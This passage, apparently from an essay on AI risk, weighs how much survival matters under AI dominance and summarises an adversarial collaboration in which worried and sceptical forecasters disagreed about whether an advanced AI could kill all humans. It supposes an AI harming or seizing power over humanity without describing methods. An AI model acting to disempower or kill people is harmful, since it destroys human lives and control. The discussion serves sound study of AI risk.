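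Others would put much more weight on survival. Billions of people already have little influence over the governments and companies that shape their lives, and few of them would call their lives worthless for that reason. Survivors might also recover if the AI failed.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and people who were sceptical. One of their main disagreements was whether killing all humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. They disagreed much less about the probability of either extinction or a large fall in population or well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent.
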